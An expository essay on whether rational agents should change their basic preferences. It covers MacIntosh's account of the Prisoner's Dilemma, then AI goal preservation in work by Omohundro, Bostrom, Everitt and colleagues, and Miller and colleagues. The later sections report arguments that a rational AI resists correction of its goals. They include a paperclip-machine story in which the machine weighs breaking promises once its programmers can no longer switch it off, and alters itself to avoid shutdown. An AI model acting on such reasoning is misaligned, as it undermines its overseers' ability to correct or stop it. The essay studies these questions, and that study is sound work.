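By the original preference, five marbles are better than none, so MacIntosh thinks the person should change his preference in both cases. The first case resembles a social dilemma because the owner can't relax while the other person wants everything, and that person gets nothing until the owner can relax. MacIntosh goes further in the second case, endorsing a change in which the person gives himself a preference and also ensures that it will be frustrated.

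In the toxin puzzle, suppose the million dollars is worth 100 to the person and the day of illness is worth -1. If she keeps her ordinary dislike of nausea, she can't intend to drink, so she gets nothing. If she comes to want to drink, she gets the money and then drinks, which is worth 99 by the preferences she started with. On Gauthier's account she would drink against her preferences, but on MacIntosh's she would be doing what she then most wants.

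MacIntosh thinks that she should change her preferences as little as the situation allows, since having a preference usually helps to satisfy it. She should go on avoiding all nausea except nausea that she had to commit herself to in order to get a million dollars, without developing a taste for being ill or regarding nausea as a good way to celebrate. The nausea feels the same in both cases, but she is comparing larger packages, one of which includes the previous night's intention and reward. Her preferences are also consistent, because she would want to drink again if the donor repeated the offer. She doesn't have to find the nausea pleasant to prefer it, just as martyrs may prefer to suffer without enjoying it.

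MacIntosh refines the preference for retaliation in the same way. A leader who needs to deter an attack should come to want retaliation only against attackers whom her readiness to retaliate could have deterred. If she learns after an attack that the enemy had irrevocably committed to it before she made any threat, she has no wish to retaliate. Her original preference for minimizing harm still governs everything else she does.

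### What Bill should come to want

MacIntosh treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as a game with two steps. The players, Bill and Rose, each first settle on their preferences, knowing that the other will see them. Each then chooses whether to cooperate, perhaps in secret. Bill's act still doesn't influence Rose's, but his preferences may, because she sees them before she chooses.

The argument depends on this reading stage. In the working matrix as it stands, Rose chooses without knowing anything about Bill's character, so changing his preferences cannot influence her, and the test requires him to keep the ones he has.

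If Rose can see Bill's preferences, he has to choose them carefully. Neither of Sen's moral rankings works, since the other-regarding ranking lets Rose exploit him and the assurance ranking gives him no decisive reason to cooperate when they choose in secret. In *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, MacIntosh adds that the assurance ranking would make Bill cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, even though he would do better by his original preferences if he took both caps.

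MacIntosh therefore recommends a longer list. From most to least preferred, Bill should want:

1. to defect against anyone he knows has defected or is likely to, anyone who would cooperate with everybody, and anyone who would defect against everybody;
2. that both cooperate;
3. to cooperate with people who choose as if the first two items headed their own list, unless he knows that they have defected or are likely to;
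4. to defect alone against such people;
5. to cooperate alone.

When Bill meets a Rose with the same list, the first item doesn't apply to her. The third item gives him a reason to cooperate with her because of what she is like, and it ranks above keeping both caps, which is now fourth. He also expects her to have the same reasons, so by cooperating he will probably get the second item too.

The table shows what each set of preferences would get him in the exchange of caps, measured by his original utilities:

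| Bill's preferences | Rose has her original preferences | Rose cooperates with everybody | Rose has MacIntosh's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| **Other-regarding** | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **MacIntosh's list** | 1 | 6 | 5 |

Bill never does worse with the list than with his original preferences, and he does better by 4 when Rose has it too. If the probability of that is *m*, the change is worth 4*m* to Bill. MacIntosh allows that changing may itself involve a loss, which Bill should then subtract. If the loss is 0.5, the change is worth making when *m* is above 1/8.

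The middle column is less attractive, because Bill gets his 6 by taking both caps from someone who gives to everybody, and he now wants to do this more than anything else on his list. MacIntosh claims that his agents are moral in a way that Hobbes's subjects are not, because they cooperate out of a wish to do their part and not from fear of a penalty. That is true of how they treat one another, but few people would call it moral to rob a generous person, and doing so ranks first on Bill's list only because his original preferences favor it.

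The list is also best only against the people in the table. Suppose that some people refuse to cooperate with anyone who would exploit a generous stranger. If Bill is likely to meet enough of them, he would do better to drop his wish to exploit such strangers. The test would then favour a different list, so this isn't a counterexample to it. But reason alone can't settle what Bill should want, since the answer depends on what other people respond to. MacIntosh accepts something similar. He says that if one faces people who will cooperate only with those who have changed their dispositions and not their preferences, one should try to change one's dispositions too.

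### Is the preference circular?

"I want to cooperate with people who want to cooperate with me" may not describe any preference, though it sounds reasonable. If Bill wants to cooperate only if Rose wants to, and Rose wants to only if Bill wants to, neither yet wants to do anything. The longer list is partly meant to avoid this circularity.

The first two items do not mention anyone else's list, so Bill can find out whether Rose has them without first determining whether he counts as the right sort of person for her. The third item refers to those two. MacIntosh also distinguishes "if Rose prefers joint cooperation, I will come to prefer to cooperate" from "I now prefer that, if Rose prefers joint cooperation, I cooperate." Bill has the second preference as soon as he changes his preferences, and only his action depends on what he learns about her.

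He doesn't have to wait for Rose to change her preferences first, either. The table shows that he loses nothing by having the list if she has kept her original preferences. His new preferences protect him much as Fligler's contract protected a lone signer.

A circle could still arise when Bill and Rose choose their acts, because each wants to defect if they know that the other is likely to defect. If each were convinced that the other would defect, both would do so, and both would have been right. MacIntosh included that condition to protect people who discover at the last moment that the other player is not going to act on her preferences. His solution works because Bill cooperates with a like-minded Rose by default, unless he makes such a discovery. It therefore removes the deadlock that defeated the assurance ranking, which came from having no information about the other player's choice,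 but it can't remove a deadlock that comes from well-founded suspicion.

### Why the change is meant to last

The reversion objection that MacIntosh raised against Gauthier seems to apply to a cooperative preference as well, since it too can do nothing more for Bill once Rose has chosen. MacIntosh thinks it doesn't apply, because Bill's original preferences are no longer there to call for the reversal. Any further change has to pass the test by his new preferences. If these are *v*, he should go back to *u* only if

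*E*ᵥ(*u*) > *E*ᵥ(*v*).

He does not go back, because doing so would lead him to defect against a like-minded Rose, and *v* ranks that below cooperating with her.

MacIntosh distinguishes the reason for having a preference from the object of the preference. This gives him a reply to a critic who says that Bill's new preference was only ever a means, and has no point once it has served its purpose. Bill had an instrumental reason for coming to want to cooperate with people like Rose, but he now wants to cooperate with them for its own sake. Similarly, a man might take up running for his health and come to love it. If his doctor then told him that it was doing nothing for his health, he could still love running.

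With this reply, MacIntosh's view recommends the same acts as Gauthier's 1984 theory, including in cases where Gauthier later changed his mind. MacIntosh thinks a person should come to want to keep even a risky promise if making it was a good bet. Suppose Bill's promise to give Rose his cap would make her only 80 per cent likely to give him hers first. To make the promise, Bill has to become someone who would want to keep it even if Rose didn't give him her cap. If she doesn't, he still gives her his, but he no longer minds in the way he would have before his preferences changed.

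The reply answers the reversion objection as MacIntosh states it. But judged by Bill's original utilities, the best preference would be one that made Rose cooperate and then vanished before his own turn, so that he could take both caps. If he could acquire such a preference, the test would favour it unless Rose could see when it would end. Lasting preferences are better for Bill only because MacIntosh assumes that each player can see both the other's present basis for choosing and what it will be when the time comes.

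### Conflicting orders

In 2013, MacIntosh extended the charge of conflicting advice from Gauthier's 1994 theory to every theory that forbids this kind of revision. Applied to Bill, the argument runs as follows:

1. A theory gives Bill a fixed aim, such as the best outcome by his original utilities, and requires him to do whatever would best advance it.
2. It forbids him to intend any act that would go against the aim.
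3. Rose will cooperate only if she sees that Bill intends to cooperate in return. Once she has cooperated, returning the favour goes against the aim, since it gets him 5 instead of 6.
4. Bill can't simply form this intention, because it is irrational by the theory. But he could take a pill that would give it to him.
5. Taking the pill would get him 5 and refusing it would get him 1, so the theory requires him to take it.
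6. Taking the pill would leave him with an intention that the theory forbids, so the theory also requires him to refuse it.

MacIntosh's argument requires only that the pill be possible. If it is, the theory describes taking it as both rational and irrational, which no true theory can do. He considers the reply that a theory of rationality gives instructions rather than descriptions, so Bill would face a dilemma rather than a contradiction. He answers that Bill still could not follow the theory.

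MacIntosh thinks the argument works against every fixed aim, including bringing about what is objectively good or obeying a universal moral law. For any such aim, there is a possible situation in which a person could advance it only by becoming willing to act against it. Writing an exception into the aim doesn't help. If someone aims to minimize harm but never to intend harm as a means, a demon could threaten to make her violate this amended aim at once unless she does something that will give her a conditional intention to violate it later. He concludes that the only consistent theory is one on which the aim itself changes in these situations.

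The argument depends on the sixth step, which assumes that if an intention is irrational, it is also irrational to do anything that would produce it. Kavka denied this when he said that a person could have good reason to expose herself to influences that would make her irrational. His view isn't obviously inconsistent. A patient may have good reason to accept an anaesthetic that will leave her confused and prone to foolish decisions for an hour. Accepting it is rational even if some of her later decisions are not, and nobody thinks this refutes the ordinary standards for good decisions.

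MacIntosh replies that rules about which intentions a person may have imply rules about which acts she may do. This would hold if the theory required people to avoid irrational intentions whatever the consequences, but a theory can classify intentions as rational or irrational without requiring that. The argument therefore succeeds only against theories that treat avoiding irrational intentions as a duty in its own right. MacIntosh's objection to Kavka's view is weaker. On Kavka's account, Bill would rationally take the pill and then irrationally give Rose his cap, while on MacIntosh's account he would be rational at both points. MacIntosh's account is tidier, but that doesn't prove that Bill's aim has to change.

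### Wants that go unsatisfied

A person who comes to hate marbles and then has five of them forced on him seems to have failed as a rational agent, since he has knowingly arranged his own frustration. MacIntosh replies that the person has only his original preference when he decides to change it, and the change serves that preference. His hatred of marbles can't give him a reason to do anything until he has it. If someone later offered to stop forcing marbles on him on condition that he came to want them forced on him, he should change his preference again, but this wouldn't show that the first change was a mistake.

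This assumes that a rational person does not have to care now about what she will want later. MacIntosh defends the assumption with the case of someone who wants to spend all his money on films but knows that at fifty he will wish he had bought a house. If he had to act on both preferences as if they were equally his own, he would have to prefer films to a house and also a house to films, and nobody can act on such a ranking.

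The defence isn't convincing. A person can give some weight to each preference and end up with a consistent ranking, just as a couple who disagree about money can agree on a budget. MacIntosh is more convincing when he says that choosing means to one's ends doesn't in itself involve concern for one's future preferences, but he has given no good reason to think that such concern is incoherent. This matters little for social dilemmas, because if Bill and Rose both adopt the conditional preference, they get 5 each, and by then they both want mutual cooperation.

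### Wants that no longer exist

If Bill stops wanting something before he gets it, there may seem to be no want left to satisfy. If so, he can't satisfy a want by dropping it, just as he can't keep a promise to someone by making sure that person never existed.

MacIntosh answers by separating satisfaction from utility. A preference is satisfied when the thing preferred comes about, but a person gets utility from this only if she still wants it then. A man who inherits the baseball cards he longed for as a child may have had a childhood wish satisfied, but he is no better off if he no longer cares about them. A rational person tries to make likely what she wants now, even if she may no longer want it, or even be alive, when it happens. People buy life insurance so that their families won't be poor after they die. They will get no utility from this, but it is not irrational to want it or to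 pay for it.

He uses the same example against two rival theories. On the first, a rational person tries to bring about what she will want at the time it happens, counting her present and future preferences alike. On the second, she tries to bring about only what she wants now and will still want then. Neither theory can explain why anyone should buy life insurance for the family's sake, because the dead don't want anything.

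This is MacIntosh's best reply, but he recognizes that it is limited because some preferences include a wish to go on having them. If Bill wants Rose's red cap because he looks forward to enjoying it, he would gain nothing by getting it through a change that left him indifferent to red caps. The conditional preference changes what he is willing to do to Rose but not his taste in caps.

### Would it still be Bill?

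A more radical objection is that people are their preferences. If so, someone who changes his preferences doesn't get what he wanted, because a different person replaces him and gets it instead. The objection sounds exaggerated when the change concerns caps, so MacIntosh takes an extreme case in which Christ wants to minimize harm and can protect his people only by acquiring the vengeful preferences of Dr Strangelove. The question is whether the person who then has those preferences could still be Christ.

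MacIntosh thinks Christ could remain himself after acquiring Strangelove's preferences, if his old preferences gave him a reason to adopt the new ones. People remain themselves when they change their beliefs in response to evidence, even if they come to believe the opposite. In his view, a person is a mind that updates itself rationally, and changing its preferences to serve its earlier ones is one way it does this. The case would be different if someone wiped Christ's brain and forced Strangelove's psychology on him, because Christ's own preferences would have played no part in the change.

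The reply shows that a change of basic preferences need not end a person's existence. But it can't support the claim that such changes are rational, because its explanation of why the person survives depends on that claim. It is also unclear what MacIntosh should say about someone who decides for good reasons to see a hypnotist. The decision is based on the person's earlier preferences, but hypnosis doesn't change preferences through reasoning. These problems don't cast doubt on Bill's survival, because he would keep his memories, most of his beliefs and nearly all of his other preferences.

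### Bad faith

Kavka, Lewis and Gauthier all considered and rejected the idea that the leader in the deterrence case might rationally come to prefer retaliation. MacIntosh reports that Kavka saw the change as a kind of corruption. The leader might acquire a tendency to act against her own preferences, add a wish to retaliate that clashed with her other preferences, or revise the whole set so thoroughly that retaliation was what she most wanted. MacIntosh agrees that the first two changes would be irrational, but he asks what standard she fails to meet if she revises the whole set. Retaliating is rational by her new preferences, and making the change was rational by her old ones.

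Comparing preferences with beliefs raises an objection. If someone offered Bill money to believe that Rose had given him her cap, and he managed to believe it for that reason, he would be irrational, however useful the money was. MacIntosh answers that beliefs have to follow the evidence, while basic preferences have nothing similar to follow. This is a good answer for anyone who agrees with Hume that no basic preference is correct or incorrect in itself.

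People who think that some things are good whatever anyone wants will not accept it. They would say that a leader who knows retaliation is bad and gets herself to want it is either deceiving herself about its value or no longer cares about what she knows. MacIntosh replies that whether a thing is good is a separate question from whether a person has reason to aim at it. The leader can still believe that retaliation does terrible harm and yet no longer have reason to avoid it. But his main support for separating the two questions is the argument from conflicting orders, and that argument does not work against Kavka's view, so the charge of bad faith remains open in the case of threats. The charge has less force against Bill, because someone who believes in objective values is unlikely to think that Bill betrayed them by losing his wish to cheat Rose.

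### Can wants change on demand?

Whether Bill should change what he wants matters only if he can, and MacIntosh describes two ways a person's preferences could change. A fully rational person's preferences would change automatically once she saw that the change would serve the preferences she already had. If a person's preferences don't change this way, she may still be able to change them by taking a pill, seeing a hypnotist, training herself with rewards or spending time with the right people.

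MacIntosh supports the first answer by pointing out that other attitudes change without any special effort. When people see rain, they believe that it is raining and change their minds about whether to take an umbrella. When they see that an act would get them what they want, they want to do it. He argues that if reason requires a change of preference, being rational is enough to make a person change it.

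The philosopher Howard Sobel suggested a difficulty with this. An argument that it would be useful to want to drink the toxin seems to support wanting to have that want, but doesn't obviously support wanting to drink. MacIntosh answers that in paradoxical choice situations, an argument for preferring something is also an argument that the thing is preferable, but this is very close to what he set out to prove.

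The comparison with belief also works against MacIntosh here. Evidence changes people's beliefs automatically, but rewards do not. Most people could not make themselves believe that it was raining if they were offered a million dollars to believe it, however clearly they saw the gain. The advantage of having a preference is more like the reward than like evidence of rain. MacIntosh needs preferences to differ from beliefs when he answers the charge of bad faith, and to resemble them when he explains how preferences change. Preferences may do both, but he has not shown that they do. He mentions Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) as a source of arguments against his position that, as of 2013, he still hoped to answer.

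MacIntosh's own examples of real change fit the second answer better. A teenager who wants other people's acceptance may find that he can get it only if he stops depending on their approval. Small children have, in his phrase, "the aims of tiny, selfish gorillas". They can't fool their parents, who won't trust them to share out treats until they care about fairness for its own sake. In both cases the change in a person's wants serves the wants he started with. But growing up takes years, and children learn to be fair through praise, blame and practice. Probably few become fair by working out that a sense of fairness would bring them more treats.

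MacIntosh concedes that people may be psychologically unable to change their preferences directly, and that someone who knows this about herself should not sign a contract for a house in the expectation of receiving the donor's million. He says that such people are not ideally rational, though they have an excuse. It is easier to believe that people can arrange for their preferences to change, and this would be enough for Bill if he expected to gain more than he gave up to do it. But then reflection would only have led him to look for a change, which a hypnotist, a habit or his friends would have to bring about.

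## Whether a rational agent would protect its utility function instead

Even if Bill could change what he wants, he might have good reason not to. People get much of what they want by working for it later, so someone who wants a thing now has a reason to keep wanting it. Several writers on artificial agents have argued from this that any rational agent would protect its utility function from change. If they are right, Bill should refuse to acquire a distaste for betrayal, even if doing so were easy.

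### Why keep the aims one has

The argument starts from David Hume's view, defended in his *Treatise* of 1739, that reason finds the means to a person's ends but does not choose or criticize the ends. Hume called reason the slave of the passions, and thought a person would not be going against reason even by choosing to let the world end rather than have a finger scratched. *Gift Game Metatheory* traces game theory's idea of rationality to this view. It accepts the view as a simplification for building models, and leaves open whether it is true of reason in general.

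If Hume is right, Bill can't discover by reasoning that it is a mistake to want both caps. He can judge a new utility function only by the one he already has, and by that standard most new ones look bad. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this to machines, arguing that almost all systems able to improve themselves would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he imagined an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against its original goal. A change of goals affects everything an agent does afterwards, so the agent has reason to be more careful about that than about almost any other act.

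The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the same idea goal-content integrity. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. He makes essentially the same argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument applies only to basic wants. An agent should often drop a derived want, as the woman with the concrete wall did when she stopped wanting a hammer.

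Suppose a machine values only paperclips and has enough steel to make 1,000. If it came to care equally about thumbtacks and split the steel between the two, it would make only 500 paperclips. It has to decide whether to change while it still cares only about paperclips, so it refuses. After the change it would be satisfied with 500 of each, but its current goal gives that satisfaction no weight.

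*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives a stronger version, in which an agent that cares only about maximizing a function will never choose an act that it can foresee would alter the function. Omohundro and Bostrom both recognize that "never" is too strong. *AI prediction case study 5* also separates the claim that an ordinary AI design could end up with Omohundro's drives from the claim that it very likely would, and finds strong evidence in his paper for the weaker claim.

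Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. But an agent that has given up a goal no longer has it, so they conclude that giving it up is not instrumentally irrational. This is convincing for a woman whose love of books simply fades, since she has made no mistake in reasoning. It is less convincing if she decides to stop loving them, because she still wants books when she makes that decision. If she expects it to leave her with fewer books, she has chosen the worse act by the utilities she has at the time.

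People sometimes choose to change what they value. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares in that way. If so, the change serves a goal he already has, and the argument for preserving goals doesn't count against it.

### Three ways to value the future

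Whether an agent protects its utility function also depends on how it calculates the effects of changing it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) studies an agent that can rewrite itself. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step, which may be its current one. The environment then sends back a percept, which is what the agent observes. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less than earlier ones.

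Their example is a machine that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that assigns 1 to everything. Suppose that it now wins 80 per cent of its games, and that it would win only 10 per cent if it no longer cared about winning. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the average game after this decision as follows:

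| Agent | How it judges the future | If it keeps its function | If it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, without foreseeing that a change would affect its play | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Realistic | By its present function, foreseeing how it would play after the change | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent submits the command to change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that, by this agent's own measure, no policy is better than giving itself the highest possible utility for everything. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may change its utility function by accident and play badly from then on. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone because it can see that a change would make it lose more games.

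More precisely, they prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will modify itself only in ways that keep it acting optimally by its original utility function. It might rewrite itself to run faster, for example. Bill Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if it strictly gains. The later theorem drops that condition, so it also covers an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily.

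A realistic agent would protect a bad utility function as well as a good one, so if its designers gave it the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to correct that goal. Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems their result leaves unsolved.

Bill is supposed to be the realistic agent in the table. If he adopted a love of mutual defection in order to enjoy it, he would be reasoning like the hedonistic agent. Under MacIntosh's test, Bill instead evaluates a new function *v* by his original function *u* and takes into account that he would act differently with *v*, as a realistic agent does. Yet MacIntosh concludes that Bill should sometimes change his function, while the theorem implies that he should make no change that matters.

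### What the theorem assumes about other people

The two results differ because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs are modification-independent, so the probability of each percept can depend on what the agent has done in the world and what it has observed, but not on how it has changed itself. They describe this as mainly a technical assumption and think it is reasonable if the agent's internal workings are protected well enough that the environment can't respond to them.

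The assumption suits a game of chess, in which the opponent responds to moves. In the exchange of caps, however, Rose's choice is one of Bill's percepts, so the assumption implies that she is just as likely to cooperate whatever his preferences are. A preference that made him cooperate would then reduce his utility by 1, as measured by *u*, so he should keep his current preferences. MacIntosh agrees about this case.

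Now suppose that she can see it. Let *q*ᵤ be the probability that she cooperates if he keeps *u*, and *q*ᵥ the probability that she cooperates if he changes to *v*. Keeping *u* is worth 5*q*ᵤ + 1 and changing is worth 5*q*ᵥ, so he should change when

*q*ᵥ − *q*ᵤ > 1/5.

Hofstadter's argument for superrationality needed a gap of the same size, but in that argument the gap came from the similarity between Bill's reasoning and Rose's. Here it arises because Bill's preferences affect what Rose does, so a causal decision theorist can accept the calculation too. If Rose is 30 per cent likely to cooperate with the old Bill and 80 per cent likely to cooperate with the new one, his expected payoff is 2.5 if he keeps *u* and 4 if he changes it.

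One of the theorem's assumptions doesn't hold here, so this isn't a counterexample. But it shows that the theorem can't determine what Bill should do in a social dilemma where the players can read each other. Without that assumption, a realistic agent would still judge every change by its original utilities, which is why it would make this change.

Hibbard says his result agrees with an earlier one by Jürgen Schmidhuber, about an agent that searches for proofs that rewriting itself would be useful. Schmidhuber concluded that such an agent can rewrite its utility function only if it first proves that the rewrite is useful according to its present function. This condition still allows some changes. Bill could meet it if he could prove that Rose's response would be worth more to him than the 1 he gives up.

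Omohundro and Bostrom had already allowed for such cases. Omohundro mentions three exceptions to his rule, two of which he considers unlikely to matter: an agent whose utility function is about that function itself, and an agent that deletes part of its function to save storage space. He credits the third to Carl Shulman. In a conflict, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even though taking revenge would leave it worse off, and then show the other side the change to deter an attack.

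Bostrom's version is closer to the exchange of caps. An agent may miss beneficial deals because its partners can't trust it to do its part. It could then make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. He adds that agents that can openly change their goals could use this ability to enforce deals with one another, which would otherwise require something like Hobbes's sovereign or Fligler's notary.

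### A machine that takes on other people's aims

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that this exception covers a vast number of situations. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They begin with a story about a machine whose programmers tell it to make as many paperclips as possible. It makes itself about as intelligent as a person, and the programmers, who can still switch it off, start to worry that it will one day turn them into paperclips.

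The machine considers promising to look after the programmers. But it would break this promise once they could no longer switch it off, and they would probably realize this. It therefore changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way, so the change is an improvement by its original utility function.

To put numbers on the story, suppose the machine would make 1,000 paperclips if it kept its utility function and survived, but that the programmers would be 90 per cent likely to switch it off first. After the change, it would use half its resources for the programmers and make 500 paperclips, but they would be only 10 per cent likely to switch it off:

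- If it keeps its utility function, it expects 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 paperclips.
- If it changes, it expects 0.9 × 500 = 450.

In general, let *s* be the share of its resources that it would still use for paperclips after the change, and let *k* and *c* be its chances of survival if it keeps its function and if it changes. The change is worth making when

*sc* > *k*.

In the example, *sc* is 0.45 and *k* is 0.1. If the programmers were less nervous and only 50 per cent likely to switch off the unchanged machine, the machine would expect 500 paperclips without the change, so it should keep its utility function.

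Miller and colleagues argue that the machine couldn't get the same result by keeping its old utility function and behaving as it would after the change, because the programmers are responding to the function itself. Changing the function is therefore part of the best course of action, and no series of other acts could replace it. They give three conditions that should hold in most cases where a change is worthwhile: the agent expects the change to lead to a better outcome by its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and they can observe its utility function at least in part. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't meet the second condition, and Miller and colleagues agree that it would probably keep its goals.

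An agent that meets all three conditions won't necessarily become more cooperative. In one of the paper's examples, two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. If one of them visibly comes to hate receiving less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20, but if both do this, they get nothing. Other people's reactions can make stubbornness or vengefulness worth acquiring, just as they can with trustworthiness.

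Another danger is that repeated changes can turn an agent against its original goal, even if it agrees to each change by the utilities it has at the time. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and each gives half its weight to the other's aim. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its aims. War would leave them with 100 of each product, while giving in would lead to 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. War is worth 100 and giving in is worth 150 under their new utility functions, so they both give in, and the machine that originally wanted only paperclips now hates them.

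Miller and colleagues suggest that when the machine first changes its utility function, it should also acquire a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original function. This safeguard needs careful design, because partners will trust the machine less if its old utilities make it easier for it to abandon the new ones. MacIntosh's Bill has no such protection, since he judges each further change only by the preferences he has by then. This hardly matters in a single exchange of caps, but it could matter a great deal to someone who changed his basic wants for every new partner.

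The paper's most extreme case shows that the freedom to change utility functions can create a social dilemma as well as remove one. Many machines compete for the resources they need to survive, and each day they are randomly paired to play a game that contains a prisoner's dilemma. They can reliably cooperate only if their utility functions show that each intends to cooperate provided the other does too. A machine gets more resources the more weight it gives to influencing others in this way, and the less it gives to its original goals. If falling slightly behind is fatal, each machine has to give its original goals a little less weight than its competitors do, until those goals have almost no weight left. Judged by their original utility functions, all the machines would do better if they agreed on a limit to these changes, but each could gain by secretly exceeding it. This outcome depends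 on strong assumptions, including that all the machines have the same technology and fail to coordinate.

### Where a promise would do as well

The two sides disagree less about rationality than they seem to. Both judge a change by the utilities the agent has before making it, and both can agree with Hume that reason is a means to ends it doesn't determine. When Bill acquires a new basic want because it will get him something he already wants, he is still using reason to serve an existing want. The two sides disagree about whether other people react to what an agent wants or only to what it does. The argument for preserving goals is sound when people react only to what the agent does. The clearest case in which they also react to what it wants is a social dilemma whose players can read each other's preferences.

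Even then, Bill needs a new utility function only if nothing less risky would win Rose's cooperation. If a promise would be enough, he should keep his current utilities. A promise is enough whenever he will still have a reason to keep it after Rose has given up her cap. He will have one if a notary is holding something of his worth 2, or if he and Rose are likely enough to meet again. In the paperclip story, the machine has to change its goal because the programmers may one day lose the power to switch it off. If they would always have that power, the machine could keep its original goal and make an ordinary promise.

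Bostrom describes another case in which an agent can keep its goals. An evidential decision theorist who believes that there are others like him might adopt an altruistic goal because doing so would be evidence that they will too. Bostrom points out that the agent could get the same result by acting each time as if he had the goal. This would work for Bill and Rose if they choose at the same time and reason alike. It wouldn't work if Bill had already seen Rose hand over her cap, because his choice would then give him no new evidence about hers, and 6 would again be better than 5.

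Reputation makes many promises credible, but Miller and colleagues argue that it would work less well among agents that can easily change themselves. An agent that had broken its word could win back trust by visibly making itself hate lying, so it would have less to lose by cheating. Others would know this and rely less on its reputation. They would also wonder why an agent that could have made itself honest had chosen not to.

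People change their basic wants slowly, if they can do it deliberately at all, so they can't repair a bad reputation so easily. This makes their ordinary promises more credible and gives them less need to change their utility functions. Rose has the least reason to trust Bill's promise if she has to act first, will never meet him again and can't expect anyone to punish him. In that case, unless Gauthier is right that Bill should keep his word anyway, she has reason to give up her cap only if he no longer wants to keep both caps.

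## Whether others must be able to see the change

Rose can respond to Bill's new preferences only if she can tell that he has them. Their gain from choosing their preferences first therefore depends on how much each learns about the other before the exchange.

### Choosing utilities, then playing

*Solving the Prisoners’ Dilemma* works through a version with only two options. Bill and Rose decide at the same time whether to keep the value they each place on ending up with both caps at 6 or lower it to 4. Each judges these options by his or her original utilities. They then see each other's decisions and play the exchange using the utilities they now have.

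The way to solve such a game is to start from the end:

- If both keep the 6, they are in the working matrix. Both defect and get 1.
- If only Bill lowers it, Rose still does better by defecting whatever he does. Bill can see this, and his distaste for betraying a cooperator gives him no reason to cooperate with a defector. Both defect and get 1.
- If both lower it, there are three equilibria. Both may cooperate, both may defect, or each may cooperate with a probability of one half. At one half, cooperating and defecting are equally good for the other player, since half of 5 is the same as half of 4 plus half of 1.

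The essay values the mixed equilibrium at 2.5, which is right by the new utilities. But Bill and Rose are choosing between utility functions by their original ones, which still put lone defection at 6. The four outcomes are equally likely, so the mixture is worth (5 + 0 + 6 + 1)/4 = 3 to each of them. The choice of utilities therefore looks like this:

| | Rose keeps 6 | Rose lowers it to 4 |
|---|---|---|
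| **Bill keeps 6** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Bill lowers it to 4** | 1, 1 | 5, 5 or 3, 3 or 1, 1 |

Lowering the 6 never leaves Bill worse off than keeping it, and may leave him much better off. *Moral Prisoners*, a sequel to the essay, suggests that when a game has several equilibria, one utility function is no worse than another if each of its equilibria is at least as good as every equilibrium under the other. Lowering the 6 meets this rule because 5, 3 and 1 are all at least 1. *Moral Prisoners* acknowledges that the rule is too strict for many other games.

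This shows that two rational people could reach cooperation by changing their utilities, but they may not. It is also an equilibrium for both to keep the 6, since neither gains by lowering it alone. Even if both lower it, they may still defect because each expects the other to.

The second danger may be smaller than it looks. Suppose the change takes an effort worth 0.1. If Rose made the effort and then defected along with Bill, she would end up with 0.9, when she could have had 1 without changing. So if Bill sees that she has changed, he has some reason to think she expects them to cooperate. This reasoning works only if he believes she thought that far ahead.

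### A change that nobody can see

Now suppose that neither can see what the other has decided. Rose has lowered the utility of 6 she gave to keeping both caps, believes that Bill has done the same, and is about to give him her cap. By his original utilities, Bill gets 5 if he really has changed and gives her his cap, but 6 if he has only pretended and keeps both, so pretending is better by 1.

Rose can work this out, so she has no reason to believe him. *Moral Prisoners* describes how both players may have a sincere change of heart and still defect, because neither knows about the other's. If a hidden change does lead Bill to give up his cap, he loses 1 by his original utilities and gains nothing.

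Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues, in *Strategic Choice of Preferences* (2010), reach the same conclusion for games in general. If players learn nothing about one another's personas (the preferences they adopt for a game) and can't reveal them through earlier behavior, nobody gains by adopting a persona that differs from their real preferences. They also point out that many models of changing preferences assume honest signals. If players could display one utility function and act on another, they would return to the equilibrium of the original game.

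*Moral Prisoners* proposes that agents make one general commitment instead of a new one for every game. It calls an agent moral if others know that, in any game, the agent will act on whichever utility function leads to the best outcome as judged by its original one. Two such agents could cooperate without examining each other each time. But they would have to show that they had made the general commitment, and the essay concedes that each would be tempted to fake it. The preference MacIntosh describes for cooperating with like-minded people has the same limitation, since Rose has to be able to see that Bill has that preference.

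### How much they need to see

Perfect sight isn't necessary. Suppose that Rose always recognizes someone who has changed, and that she detects someone who is pretending with probability *p*. (This *p* has nothing to do with the probability that Bill cooperates.) If Bill changes, he gets 5. If he pretends, he gets 1 when she detects him and 6 when she doesn't, which is worth

1·*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 5*p*.

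Changing is at least as good when 5 ≥ 6 − 5*p*, or

*p* ≥ 1/5.

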